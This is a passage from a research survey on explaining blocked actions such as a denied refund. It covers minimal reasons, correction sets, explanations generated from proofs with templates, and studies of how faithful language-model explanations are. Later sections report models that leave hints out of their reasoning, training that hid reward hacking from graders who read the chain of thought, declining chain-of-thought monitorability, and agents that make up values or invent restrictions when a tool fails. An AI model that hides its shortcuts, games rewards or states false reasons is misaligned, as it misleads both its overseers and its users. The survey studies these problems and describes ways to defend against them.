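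*Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes a common way to list reasons and corrections together. The program picks a set of facts it has not yet explored. If the set contradicts the rules, the program shrinks it to a minimal reason, as the deletion algorithm does. If not, the program adds facts until adding any other would cause a contradiction, and the facts left over form a correction set. For example, starting from {above 100, within 30 days}, it could add neither the card mismatch nor the missing approval, so those two facts form a correction set. In *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, Liffiton and Sakallah use the relationship between satisfiable and unsatisfiable sets to find every minimal reason. When that would take too long, Liffiton, Previti and colleagues recommend a partial list.

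A correction computed from a partial list of reasons may miss a reason the program has not reached, and then the customer is blocked again. A correction found by growing a satisfiable set avoids this problem because the solver has already confirmed that the remaining facts are compatible with an approval.

### When a true reason gives bad advice

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measures how often language models' explanations fail in this way. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over $100,000 and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained only that the assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

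Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing the person's request. By the hitting-set relation, this holds exactly when the cited facts include at least one from every minimal reason. Citing a single minimal reason is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others.

The study covers seven rule systems. Two are example policies for a document store and for GitHub, written in Cedar, a language for access rules. Two come from Gatekeeper, which accepts or rejects software that users want to run on a cluster of computers. The other three are US eligibility rules for food assistance (SNAP), public housing and federal student aid. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons had no single reason that was enough. The exception was the GitHub policy, where the reasons share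 a fact about the user's role and any one of them is enough.

Twenty models each explained up to 420 denials, half of which had several reasons, and answered every prompt five times. Another model extracted the facts each explanation cited, and a program tested whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. One author labeled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same conclusion as the automatic extraction on 95% of them.

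With the default prompt, which asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, the models usually gave a true reason. On denials with several reasons, 74% to 97% of explanations named a reason the policy had applied, and 23% to 99% were recourse-valid, depending on the model. Gemma-3-12B had the lowest recourse-valid share, although 88% of its explanations named a true reason.

The failures became more common as the number of reasons grew:

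| Minimal reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Two of the frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 99% across all denials with several reasons. For models this strong, the problem occurs mostly in cases with many reasons. Arunkumar drew the cases from all possible combinations of facts, so the study doesn't show how many real applicants have four reasons against them.

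These results apply when the model can read the policy. Arunkumar also had models explain denials given only the request and the decision, like the agent in section 1 that cannot see the monitor's rules. Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

### What supplying the reasons changed

Three small models answered a longer series of prompts about the denials that had several reasons. For the last two prompts, a program computed the content from the rules, and the model only had to put it into words. The table gives the share of explanations that were recourse-valid.

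| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person exactly what to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Explain to the person, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Name every reason, without seeing the policy | 71% | 81% | 55% |
| Name every rule that causes the denial | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Smallest sufficient change supplied | 90% | 79% | 58% |
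| Every minimal reason supplied | 98% | over 99% | 87% |

Asking what to change made almost no difference, even though that is what the customer wants to know. Asking for every rule helped much more, but it also made the small models more likely to cite facts unrelated to the denial. Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B could name most of the reasons when asked, so their short notes failed largely because they left reasons out.

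Supplying every reason worked best for all three. Supplying the smallest change did worse, which is surprising because that change is certain to reverse the decision. Part of the gap comes from the measurement, which counts only facts presented as reasons, and some explanations presented the change as advice. The automatic extraction also missed a fact in 2% to 8% of explanations.

Recourse validity is also generous, because it counts an explanation as valid if any change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. Arunkumar therefore had a program carry out the changes that explanations actually proposed. These led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases under the prompt that asked what to change, and in 30% to 69% when the prompt supplied the smallest change needed. So a small model often fails to turn the correct answer into usable advice even when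 that answer is in the prompt. The study did not run this test on explanations written from the full list of reasons, so the 87% to over 99% in the table is an upper limit on how often their advice would work.

Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't catch the problem. Arunkumar measured how well such checks separate recourse-valid explanations from the others, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the small open models, checking for a true reason scored 0.93 on denials with one reason but 0.49 on denials with several. Three language models used as judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked instead whether the request would be allowed if the person changed the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A developer who has the formal rules can answer the second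 question exactly, without a judge.

### Answering the question a person asked

People who ask for a reason often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation shows why the system produced one outcome rather than another. A program can use a solver to produce the content of this explanation by adding the alternative as a constraint and looking for a minimal reason why it cannot hold.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, do this for optimization problems, where the system has picked the best of many possible solutions. In their main example, a program plans a six-semester degree and puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. A student asks why it is not in semester 4. The program adds the constraint that the course takes place in semester 4, along with a constraint that the new plan must be at least as good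 as the old one, and searches for a minimal conflict. There are three possible results:

- The alternative conflicts with the rules, so it is impossible.
- The conflict also involves the requirement to be as good as the old plan, so the alternative is possible but worse.
- There is no conflict, so the alternative is just as good.

The student cannot take Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. Both courses that can follow it run only in spring, so the student would take one in semester 6. A compulsory course that comes after them runs only in autumn, after the degree has ended.

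Lera-Leri and colleagues then asked GPT-4o why the course was not in semester 3, giving it the plan and the data but no solver result. It answered that this would violate the prerequisites of later courses. The solver found no conflict, because the student could still take the next course in semester 4 and the compulsory one in semester 5. The correct answer was therefore that the course could have been in semester 3. The question implied that something ruled this out, and GPT-4o gave a false reason that matched the assumption. This is a single example with a model from 2024, but the same error can occur with refunds. If a customer asks "Why is my refund too late?", a program can detect that lateness is in none of the minimal reasons and begin the explanation by correcting her.

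A language model can leave reasons out of an explanation even when it is given the correct set. When GPT-4o received the conflicting constraints as a plain list, its explanations mentioned 64% of the relevant reasons in degree planning and 69% in project scheduling. When the prompt also showed which constraints were connected, coverage rose to 84% and 85%. The plain list was sufficient for conflicts with fewer than five reasons.

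*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses the same approach for hospital schedules, with fixed templates in place of a language model. In one example, a user asks why a nurse named Howard did not get a certain day shift. The program forces that shift into the schedule and reports which policies the new schedule breaks. The solver could not finish its search, so the program stopped it and used the latest schedule the solver had found, which broke another nurse's shift preference. The explanation still says that "all possible schedules would violate policies". An unfinished search does not prove this, so even an explanation built from templates can overstate a solver's result.

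*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers follow-up questions about plans. In a small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. The one minimal conflict is {dinner, match}, and the corrections are to drop one or the other. The system answers "why" questions from the conflicts and "how" questions from the corrections. The question also narrows down the reasons. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks why dinner is missing, the system considers only conflicts between dinner and things already in the plan.

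Some narrowing is necessary, because the task in Fouilhé and colleagues' user study had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 corrections. Half of the 131 participants chose questions from a menu and read template answers, while the others asked questions in their own words and got answers from GPT-4.1-mini. The second group found the explanations more helpful, but its plans scored about the same (an average of 20.8 out of 27, against 20.5). The study did not measure whether the model's summaries of the conflicts were correct. Higher ratings without a clear gain in results are weak evidence for the explanations, since users could also rate plausible but unfaithful answers highly.

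### Shortest, most useful or all

Lera-Leri and colleagues prefer the smallest conflict because short explanations are easier to understand. This works when a single conflict answers the question, as it did for the student, but it is a poor rule for blocked actions. The shortest reason for the refund block is {cards differ}, and a customer who is told only that will fail on the second attempt.

Leaving the choice to a language model is no better. Arunkumar tested this on an invented monitor for an agent's tool calls, in which several rules could block the same call. When a prompt said that the first matching rule decides, reversing the order of the rules never changed a decision but did change how often the explanations were recourse-valid. When the prompt said that order did not matter, five open models most often named a rule about writing to unknown domains, seemingly choosing striking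 reasons over short ones.

Corrections are more useful to someone who wants to act, but the system has to know what the person is asking for. If the customer wants her 180 dollars back, the amount is part of the request, and {card, approval} is the only correction left. An agent that treats the amount as open might choose {card, amount} and refund only 100 dollars. Arunkumar found a similar case in a Gatekeeper policy that exempts updates. Every denial had the same easy correction, submitting the request as an update, which doesn't help someone who wants to start something new.

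However, a correction doesn't give the whole reason. "Use card A and get a manager's approval" leaves out the 100-dollar limit, so the customer can't tell whether the rule applies to her. A short sentence about the rule behind each change would fix this. Auditors, who look for patterns such as fraud, need every minimal reason.

Reporting every reason to everyone also causes problems. Under a US regulation on credit denials, which Arunkumar cites, lenders must state their main reasons, but the official guidance is that listing more than four will probably not help the applicant. A full list also makes it easier to probe an access policy for gaps. But people may not accept a mere hint that more reasons exist. Merhout and Inclezan's explanation of Howard's schedule ended with a note that other schedules might break other policies. Five of the 12 people they surveyed wanted more information,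 and one asked for all the reasons instead of the note.

Sometimes there is no correction to report. In the three US eligibility systems, between 45% and 86% of the denials with several reasons depended on something the applicant could not change, such as citizenship, or on the type of aid requested. Arunkumar did not measure whether models tell applicants this. The shop has the same problem with an order that is 45 days old. An explanation could correctly list the wrong card, the missing approval and the late date, and the customer might still go looking for a manager, so it also needs to tell her that nothing she does will make this refund possible.

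## Generating text from proofs with fixed rules

Once a program has selected the reasons for a block, it can write the explanation without a language model. Programs have turned mathematical proofs into English since the 1970s by attaching a sentence pattern to each kind of proof step and filling in the names and numbers. If the patterns are right, the text cannot include a reason that is missing from the proof, but making the text readable has been harder.

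### Turning a proof into paragraphs

According to Huang's *Planning Argumentative Texts*, Chester's EXPOUND (1976) put the steps of a proof in order and then translated them one by one with templates. Text of this kind gets long because formal proofs justify even obvious conclusions in full. *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable, 1999) gives an example from the proof assistant Nuprl in which eight steps expand into 674 primitive ones. EXPOUND left out certain low-level steps. Coscoy's 1990s generator for the proof assistant Coq covered every step but merged neighboring steps of the same form into one sentence.

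Huang (1994) traced the problem to the proof steps, which rearrange logical symbols, whereas a mathematician applies a definition or a theorem. Huang's system, PROVERB, therefore rebuilds the proof from larger steps before it writes any text. For example, given that a belongs to U and U is a subset of the set F, a single step applies the definition of subset to conclude that a belongs to F.

| Stage | Result |
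|---|---|
| Input proof | "U is a subset of F" means that every x in U is in F. U is a subset of F, so every x in U is in F. So if a is in U, then a is in F. And a is in U, so a is in F. |
| Lift to larger steps | a is in U and U is a subset of F, so a is in F, by the definition of subset |
| Text planning | One "Derive" act with two reasons, a conclusion and a method |
| Choosing what to mention | State that a is in U; omit that U is a subset of F; omit the definition |
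| Wording | "Since a is an element of U, a is an element of F." |

To lift a proof, PROVERB tests whether a definition or theorem used in it leads directly from earlier statements to the conclusion. The definition of subset does so, and the program drops the steps in between. In a longer proof about groups, the lift reduced 134 lines to 15 steps, 11 of which apply a definition or theorem.

Text planning matters more when a proof has several steps. PROVERB has standard layouts for common forms of argument, such as a proof by cases. If no layout fits, it usually moves to the step that has the most in common with what it just mentioned. A refund explanation planned this way would finish with the cards before turning to the approval.

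The finished sentence in the table omits the premise that U is a subset of F. This does no harm in the proof about groups, because the text has already established that premise, but without it the conclusion doesn't follow. A refund generator that omitted premises in the same way could write "Since the refund is 180 dollars, it needs approval" without stating the limit.

Huang still found the output "tedious and inflexible" compared with a textbook. The lift also works poorly on proofs that rely mainly on contradiction. This may limit its use on solver proofs like those in section 3, which assume that the refund is allowed and derive a contradiction.

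Holland-Minkley and colleagues avoided having to lift proofs to a higher level by starting from larger steps. Nuprl users build proofs from tactics, which are programs that carry out many primitive steps at once. Nine people translated short Nuprl proofs about integers into English, and in 64% of 280 matches, one tactic step corresponded to exactly one sentence. A generator can therefore plan roughly one sentence per step. The proofs came from a library written to be readable, so proofs found by a solver may not divide into sentences as neatly. More recent systems, such as that of Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), use language models to word and summarize the steps.

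### Explaining obligations instead of steps

In *A Generic Software Safety Document Generator*, Denney and Venkatesan describe a generator that explains a program's proof obligations, the conditions that must hold for the program to be safe, but leaves out the proof steps. They worked at NASA on certifying programs that other software had written. For each program, a tool computes the obligations and a theorem prover then proves them.

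They had two reasons. A simplifier rewrites the obligations before the prover starts, which makes it hard to reproduce the whole proof faithfully. The simplified formulas are also hard to trace back to lines of the program. They argue that readers lose little, because the obligations alone give enough insight into why a program is safe.

One example is a three-line program that declares an array with places 0 to 9, sets x to 0, and writes to place x. The obligation is that x lies between 0 and 9. The generator traces x back to the line that set it and explains that the access is safe because that line gave x a value within the range. A different safety policy requires only that every variable has a value before the program uses it. Under that policy, the generator explains only where x got its value.

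The argument also applies well to blocked actions, since customers need to know the broken rules and the facts rather than how the solver reached a contradiction. However, an obligation is only a condition that should hold, so a program must not present it as true until the prover has proved it.

Moreira and Campos (2024), in *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, generate text from the failures that a model checker finds. In their example, a washing machine's error code must be 0 unless the machine is in its error state. The model checker finds a path that breaks this requirement. The machine is overloaded, so it enters the error state with code 4. Someone then removes some laundry, and the machine leaves the error state to check its door, but the code stays at 4.

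Moreira and Campos's tool compares the form of the requirement ("always A or B") with a library of templates, takes the first one that fits, and fills it with values from the path. The text gives the requirement, identifies the last state as the one that breaks it, and reports the code and the machine's state there. It doesn't explain that the code was left over from the overload, which an engineer still has to work out. If no template fits, the tool reports that. They had not yet tested the explanations on users.

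### A template for the blocked refund

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) describes simple templates that explain why someone opened a patient's medical record. Each template pairs a database query with a sentence such as "{patient} had an appointment with {user} on {date}", and the program can use the sentence only if the query finds a matching appointment. The appointment may not be why that person opened the record, so the explanation can be true but unfaithful. A monitor's templates avoid this problem because the broken rule they report is the reason for the block.

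The refund needs five templates:

| Used when | Sentence |
|---|---|
| The monitor blocks the refund | This refund breaks {number} of our rules. |
| Rule 1 is broken | {Paying card} paid for the order, but the refund would go to {receiving card}. |
| Rule 2 is broken | The refund is {amount} dollars, refunds above {limit} dollars need a manager's approval, and we have no record of one. |
| Rule 3 is broken | The order is {age} days old, and we only give refunds within {window} days. |
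| A correction exists | To get the refund, {changes} within the next {days left} days. |

For the 180-dollar refund, they produce this text:

> This refund breaks 2 of our rules. Card A paid for the order, but the refund would go to card B. The refund is also for 180 dollars, and we have no record of the manager's approval needed for refunds above 100 dollars. To get the refund, you would need to switch to card A and get a manager's approval within the next 18 days.

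The last sentence comes from a correction computed as in section 5, because the list of broken rules does not include the age of the order.

This text is faithful by construction. The program prints a sentence only when its condition holds, and that condition guarantees the sentence is true. The reasons therefore have full soundness for every refund. They also have full coverage, because every rule has a sentence. The 30-day answer cannot appear because rule 3 is not in the certificate. A person can confirm this by reviewing five templates once, whereas a language model could make a new mistake on any refund.

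### How templates can go wrong

The guarantee fails if a single template is wrong. Moreira and Campos's published library includes a template that would produce a false explanation for their own washing machine. The explanation would say that the error code is not 0 and that "despite this" the machine is in the error state. The machine had already left the error state by then. Being in the error state with a nonzero code also satisfies the requirement, so the sentence does not describe a violation. The tool gave a correct explanation because another matching template came first in the library.

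A correct template can become wrong when someone changes the rule. If the template had "100" typed into it and the shop raised its limit to 150 dollars, every approval explanation would give the wrong limit. The refund template avoids this by reading the limit from the rule. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) suggests attaching documentation to each rule for use in explanations, which would also make it easier to update the documentation along with the rule.

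Phrases that are correct separately can be misleading together. In one of Denney and Venkatesan's examples, a loop runs i from 0 to 9, d is 5, and the program writes to element d+i of a ten-element array only when i is below 5. The program is safe because d+i never exceeds 9 when the write happens. But according to the generated explanation, d+i is between 0 and 9 "for each value of the loop index i from 0 to 9", although d+i is 14 when i is 9. The condition on i appears in a parenthesis near the start of the explanation, and readers have to apply it to the later phrase to make sense of the text.

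Names can also confuse readers. Holland-Minkley and colleagues' generator wrote sentences about "imax", Nuprl's name for the larger of two integers, without explaining it. Readers will at least notice a name they don't know, but they can misunderstand a familiar one without realizing it. If the shop's program counted "age" from the delivery date, the template would print "The order is 32 days old" for an order the customer placed 40 days ago.

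The same Nuprl text also omits a step in its last case. The formal proof establishes that c is 0 and substitutes this value, but the text states the result without mentioning that c is 0, so a reader can't follow the argument.

Explanations that leave nothing out can become very long. Denney and Venkatesan report that their documents can exceed a hundred pages for complex programs. They let users request only the parts about certain lines or variables, and they rank the explanations so that trivial ones, such as setting a variable to a constant, can be hidden. Five sentences about a refund don't need this filtering, but an auditor with thousands of blocks to review would need it. Any ranking also raises the question from section 5 of which reasons to leave out.

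### Templates for chains of rules

The refund rules are independent of one another, so one sentence per rule works well. But many business rules build on the results of others. Suppose that under one rule, a company controls another if it owns more than half of it, and a second rule also counts shares held through companies it already controls. A proof that one bank controls another could then involve any number of companies, and a text with one sentence per step would soon be tedious.

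*Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for rules written in Datalog, a logic language for deriving new facts from a database. It applies the method to financial rules encoded by the Central Bank of Italy. A program analyzes how the rules connect, identifies a finite set of reasoning patterns, and generates explanations from them. This resembles PROVERB's lift, except that the program analyzes the rules and can do so before any proof exists.

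Colombo and colleagues report that their method's explanations are comparable in quality to those of language models. They also guarantee that the explanations are correct and complete, whereas language models may leave out critical facts. The guarantee covers the reasoning but not the business rules. Their method also keeps confidential data away from outside services. *Please, Vadalog, tell me why* (2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, describes a system that used a language model to put the reasoning into words.

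Fixed rules can be combined safely with a language model. The model could improve the wording of each pattern in advance, with blanks in place of names and amounts, and a person could approve the result. The model would then affect the style of the explanations but not which reasons are given in a particular case.

### Sentences that a program can parse

Controlled languages are forms of English restricted so that a program can translate every sentence into logic. Moreira and Campos describe AnaCon, a tool that uses one for contracts and other normative texts. A user writes the text in the controlled language, and the tool translates it into logic, looks for conflicts, and explains any it finds in the same language. A shop that wrote its refund policy this way could write its explanations in the same kind of sentence.

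Mathematicians have several such languages. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Visored*, compare their own system with two earlier ones:

- Naproche accepts proofs in a fixed subset of mathematical English, translates them into logic and has automated provers check each step.
- Verbose Lean adds commands to Lean that read like English or French. It is meant for teaching, and Lean checks the proof.
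- Visored accepts sentence patterns such as "Assume …", "Since …, …" and "Then …", which developers can extend by editing a file. "Thus", "hence" and "therefore" all have the same meaning. Visored rejects any sentence outside its patterns and points to the place where it failed.

Visored was designed for language models, which have seen far more ordinary mathematical writing than formal proofs. In a test on 244 competition and textbook problems, Claude wrote proofs and revised them after reading Visored's error messages. Visored accepted proofs for 222 problems (91%), but only for 7 of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhai and colleagues added missing rules to Visored during the test, so these figures show what the language can express rather than how well it would handle new problems.

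A language model could write explanations of blocked actions under the same restriction, and a program could reject any sentence it couldn't parse. But an explanation can mislead even if each sentence follows logically. Visored's solver fills in routine steps that the writer leaves out. Suppose a policy checker did the same and received the explanation "The order is 12 days old. Therefore the refund is not allowed." Both statements are true, and the solver could derive the second from the mismatched cards. The checker would accept the text, and the customer would think her order was too old. To catch this, the checker would have to compare the facts in the text with those in the certificate, which do not include the order's age.

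## How often language models misstate the reasons behind an answer

A template can print only the reasons that a program selected, but somebody has to write and maintain a sentence for every rule. A language model doesn't need these sentences and can answer follow-up questions, but it can also give reasons that played no part in the decision. Researchers have mostly studied this problem without a formal monitor. They have a model answer a question and explain its answer, then test whether the explanation includes what influenced the answer.

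Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out factors that affected the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A), followed by a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A) and justified it using the content of the question. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the pattern. The shoppers in section 1 similarly gave a reason that could not explain their choice when they praised the softness of identical stockings.

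*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason at length. Each model answered every multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

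A model may also switch by chance, and the scores correct for this. Suppose there are n options, and the model switches to the hinted one on a share p of the questions and to some other new option on a share q. If chance switches spread evenly over the options, the share of switches to the hint that the hint actually caused is

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

The score is the share of switches where the model mentions the hint, divided by α. For example, with four options, p = 30% and q = 6%, α is 0.9, so a model that mentions the hint in 36% of its switches scores 40%.

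*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar test on several families of reasoning models. The results varied widely between models, but every family acknowledged hints that exert social pressure, such as the user's own opinion, less often than hints that involve breaking a rule. The results also varied with the scoring method. A language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a combination of text patterns and another model rated 82.6% as faithful. Both figures are far above those of Chen and colleagues, but the models and judges differ, so this doesn't establish that reasoning has become more faithful.

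The same study compared the chain of thought with the answer that the user sees. Models often acknowledged the hint in their reasoning and then left it out of the answer. The researchers measured this by matching keywords, so the size of the gap is approximate. When an action is blocked, the customer usually reads only the final answer, and so may miss a reason that appears in the model's reasoning.

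### Contradictory answers

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using hints, which are artificial. The study asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. Because the two arguments support opposite conclusions, a bias toward "yes" or "no" explains the answers better than the arguments do.

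This happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out three quarters of the hints in the first test but almost never contradicted itself in the second. Both results can hold because the second test detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to a contradiction, so a model that gets the right answer some other way and then makes up an argument for it will pass.

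### Three kinds of test

Researchers cannot read a model's reasons directly, so they change something and observe the effect. Most tests follow one of these designs:

| Test | What researchers change | Sign of an unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | They add a hint to the question | The answer follows the hint, but the explanation omits it |
| Counterfactual edit | They change one fact in the input | The answer changes, but the explanation omits that fact |
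| Altered reasoning | They shorten or corrupt the chain of thought | The answer stays the same |

Tests with planted cues may not show how faithfully a model reports its reasoning on hard problems, because the model may not need to reason about the test question at all. METR (2025) describes a Google DeepMind paper by Emmons and colleagues, which found that the chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. This criticism applies less to explanations of blocked actions, because a model can write "We only give refunds within 30 days" without working anything out.

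The planted-cue test also provides no evidence when a model ignores the hint, and some newer models follow wrong hints less often than those Chen and colleagues tested. The cases where a model does follow the hint may then be too few or too unusual to estimate a general rate.

Counterfactual edits change ordinary facts instead of adding hints, but they can mislead when a decision has several sufficient reasons. Suppose a model, rather than a formal monitor, refuses the 180-dollar refund because of the card and the missing approval, either of which would be enough. If researchers add an approval, the model still refuses because of the card, and the test wrongly suggests that the missing approval played no part. Researchers can avoid this by changing facts in combination, although the number of combinations grows quickly. An explanation can also pass by repeating every fact in the request,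 since the edited fact will be among them, so a good test must also penalize irrelevant reasons.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model continue from there. The effect on answers varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended less on their written reasoning. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Cutting the reasoning short avoids that problem. In either test, a changed answer shows only that the model used the written reasoning, which could still leave out other influences on the answer.

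### Newer models

Much of the work from 2026 measures monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines this as how well one can identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The overseer here is typically another language model that reads the chain of thought, rather than a formal monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a set of tests for monitorability, including some that intervene on the model's input.

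The OpenAI study used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains when asked to. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may write reasoning that omits what decided the answer. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when they were better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models could both increase control. The researchers call the measures imperfect, since a model that can leave something out may not do so, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

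The outlook had seemed better in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning and that further training after the initial stage reduced it. However, Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control, which nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models showed many of the properties that make models monitorable weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

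### Training explanations to look good

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) documents how training can remove reasons from a model's written reasoning while they still affect its behavior. In a passage that Cheng quotes, the report describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

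| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept discussing its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them when the grader could see its reasoning.

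If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, there were roughly 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Hacks the text didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the text's vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer.

A company could make the same mistake with a refund agent. If it trained the agent on customers' ratings, and customers preferred the familiar 30-day answer to a longer one about cards and approvals, training would make the false answer more common. If the company also penalized "I don't know why the refund was blocked", the agent would stop writing that sentence without getting any better at identifying the reason.

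Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders were accidentally able to see the chain of thought. OpenAI judged that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed. However, Chen and colleagues found that models can learn to hide shortcuts even when training does not penalize their reasoning. Models trained on tasks with a flaw in the scoring exploited it almost every time, but on most tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

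Penalizing only the final answer may not protect the reasoning either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* studies how such a penalty can also affect the reasoning. In one experiment, a model had to work out whether an object would activate a detector, and the researchers penalized it for using the word "detector" in its answer. They checked whether the word also appeared less often in the chain of thought.

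Training can also make reasoning more informative, depending on the reward. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output, which roughly means that reading the reasoning helps someone predict the output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. Unlike the reward that caused the problem in the refund example, this one doesn't depend on whether the text looks good to a reader.

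### When the cause is on record

Researchers can score an explanation of a blocked action against the monitor's certificate, so they don't have to plant a hint or edit the request to find the cause.

A known answer also makes scoring more consistent. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two language models judged the same runs of AI agents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.58 when they sorted the agents' behavior into categories and 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with the correct ones.

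The 25% and 39% from the hint tests therefore don't estimate how often a model will misstate a monitor's reasons. In those tests, the hint influenced the model, so the cause was in its computation even if the text omitted it. A model that never received the certificate can only guess at the monitor's reasons, even if it reports its own reasoning honestly. Arunkumar's models did much worse at explaining denials when they could not see the policy (section 5).

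### Agents' accounts of failed and denied calls

Very few studies examine how agents explain a denied tool call. Arunkumar did so in experiments on formal policies, but gave the models a denial to explain when they were not in the middle of a task. The closest other evidence comes from studies of agents whose tools fail.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool that never returned a usable value. For example, a user might ask for an account balance, and the tool would return garbled text. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or blamed a restriction that did not exist, as in "I am not able to access account balances." They gave the judge the tool's description because the judge needed it to determine that the tool does provide balances.

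The main results cover 688 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The neutral prompt contained no instruction about tool results, while the deployment prompt contained an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
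| Outdated or unavailable information | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| An explicit server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| An explicit timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The model reported failures honestly when the tool marked them as errors. It did worst when the tool reported success but withheld the value, which is how some systems handle missing permissions. The 45.3% figure somewhat overstates how often the model made up a value, because an answer such as "The balance is [REDACTED]" also counts as dishonest.

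Invented reasons made up only 1.7% of responses under the neutral prompt and about 0.1% under the deployment prompt. Nearly all the other dishonest responses presented a value. But the model had little occasion to invent a policy, since the user asked for a number, not an explanation. According to Sethi and colleagues, an earlier study by Singh found that unfaithful refusals increased when the prompt contained additional safety language. A refund agent's prompt is likely to contain such language.

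Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Similarly, a monitor that returns an explicit "blocked" status instead of an empty result makes the agent more likely to report the block. The agent still needs the certificate to give the reason.

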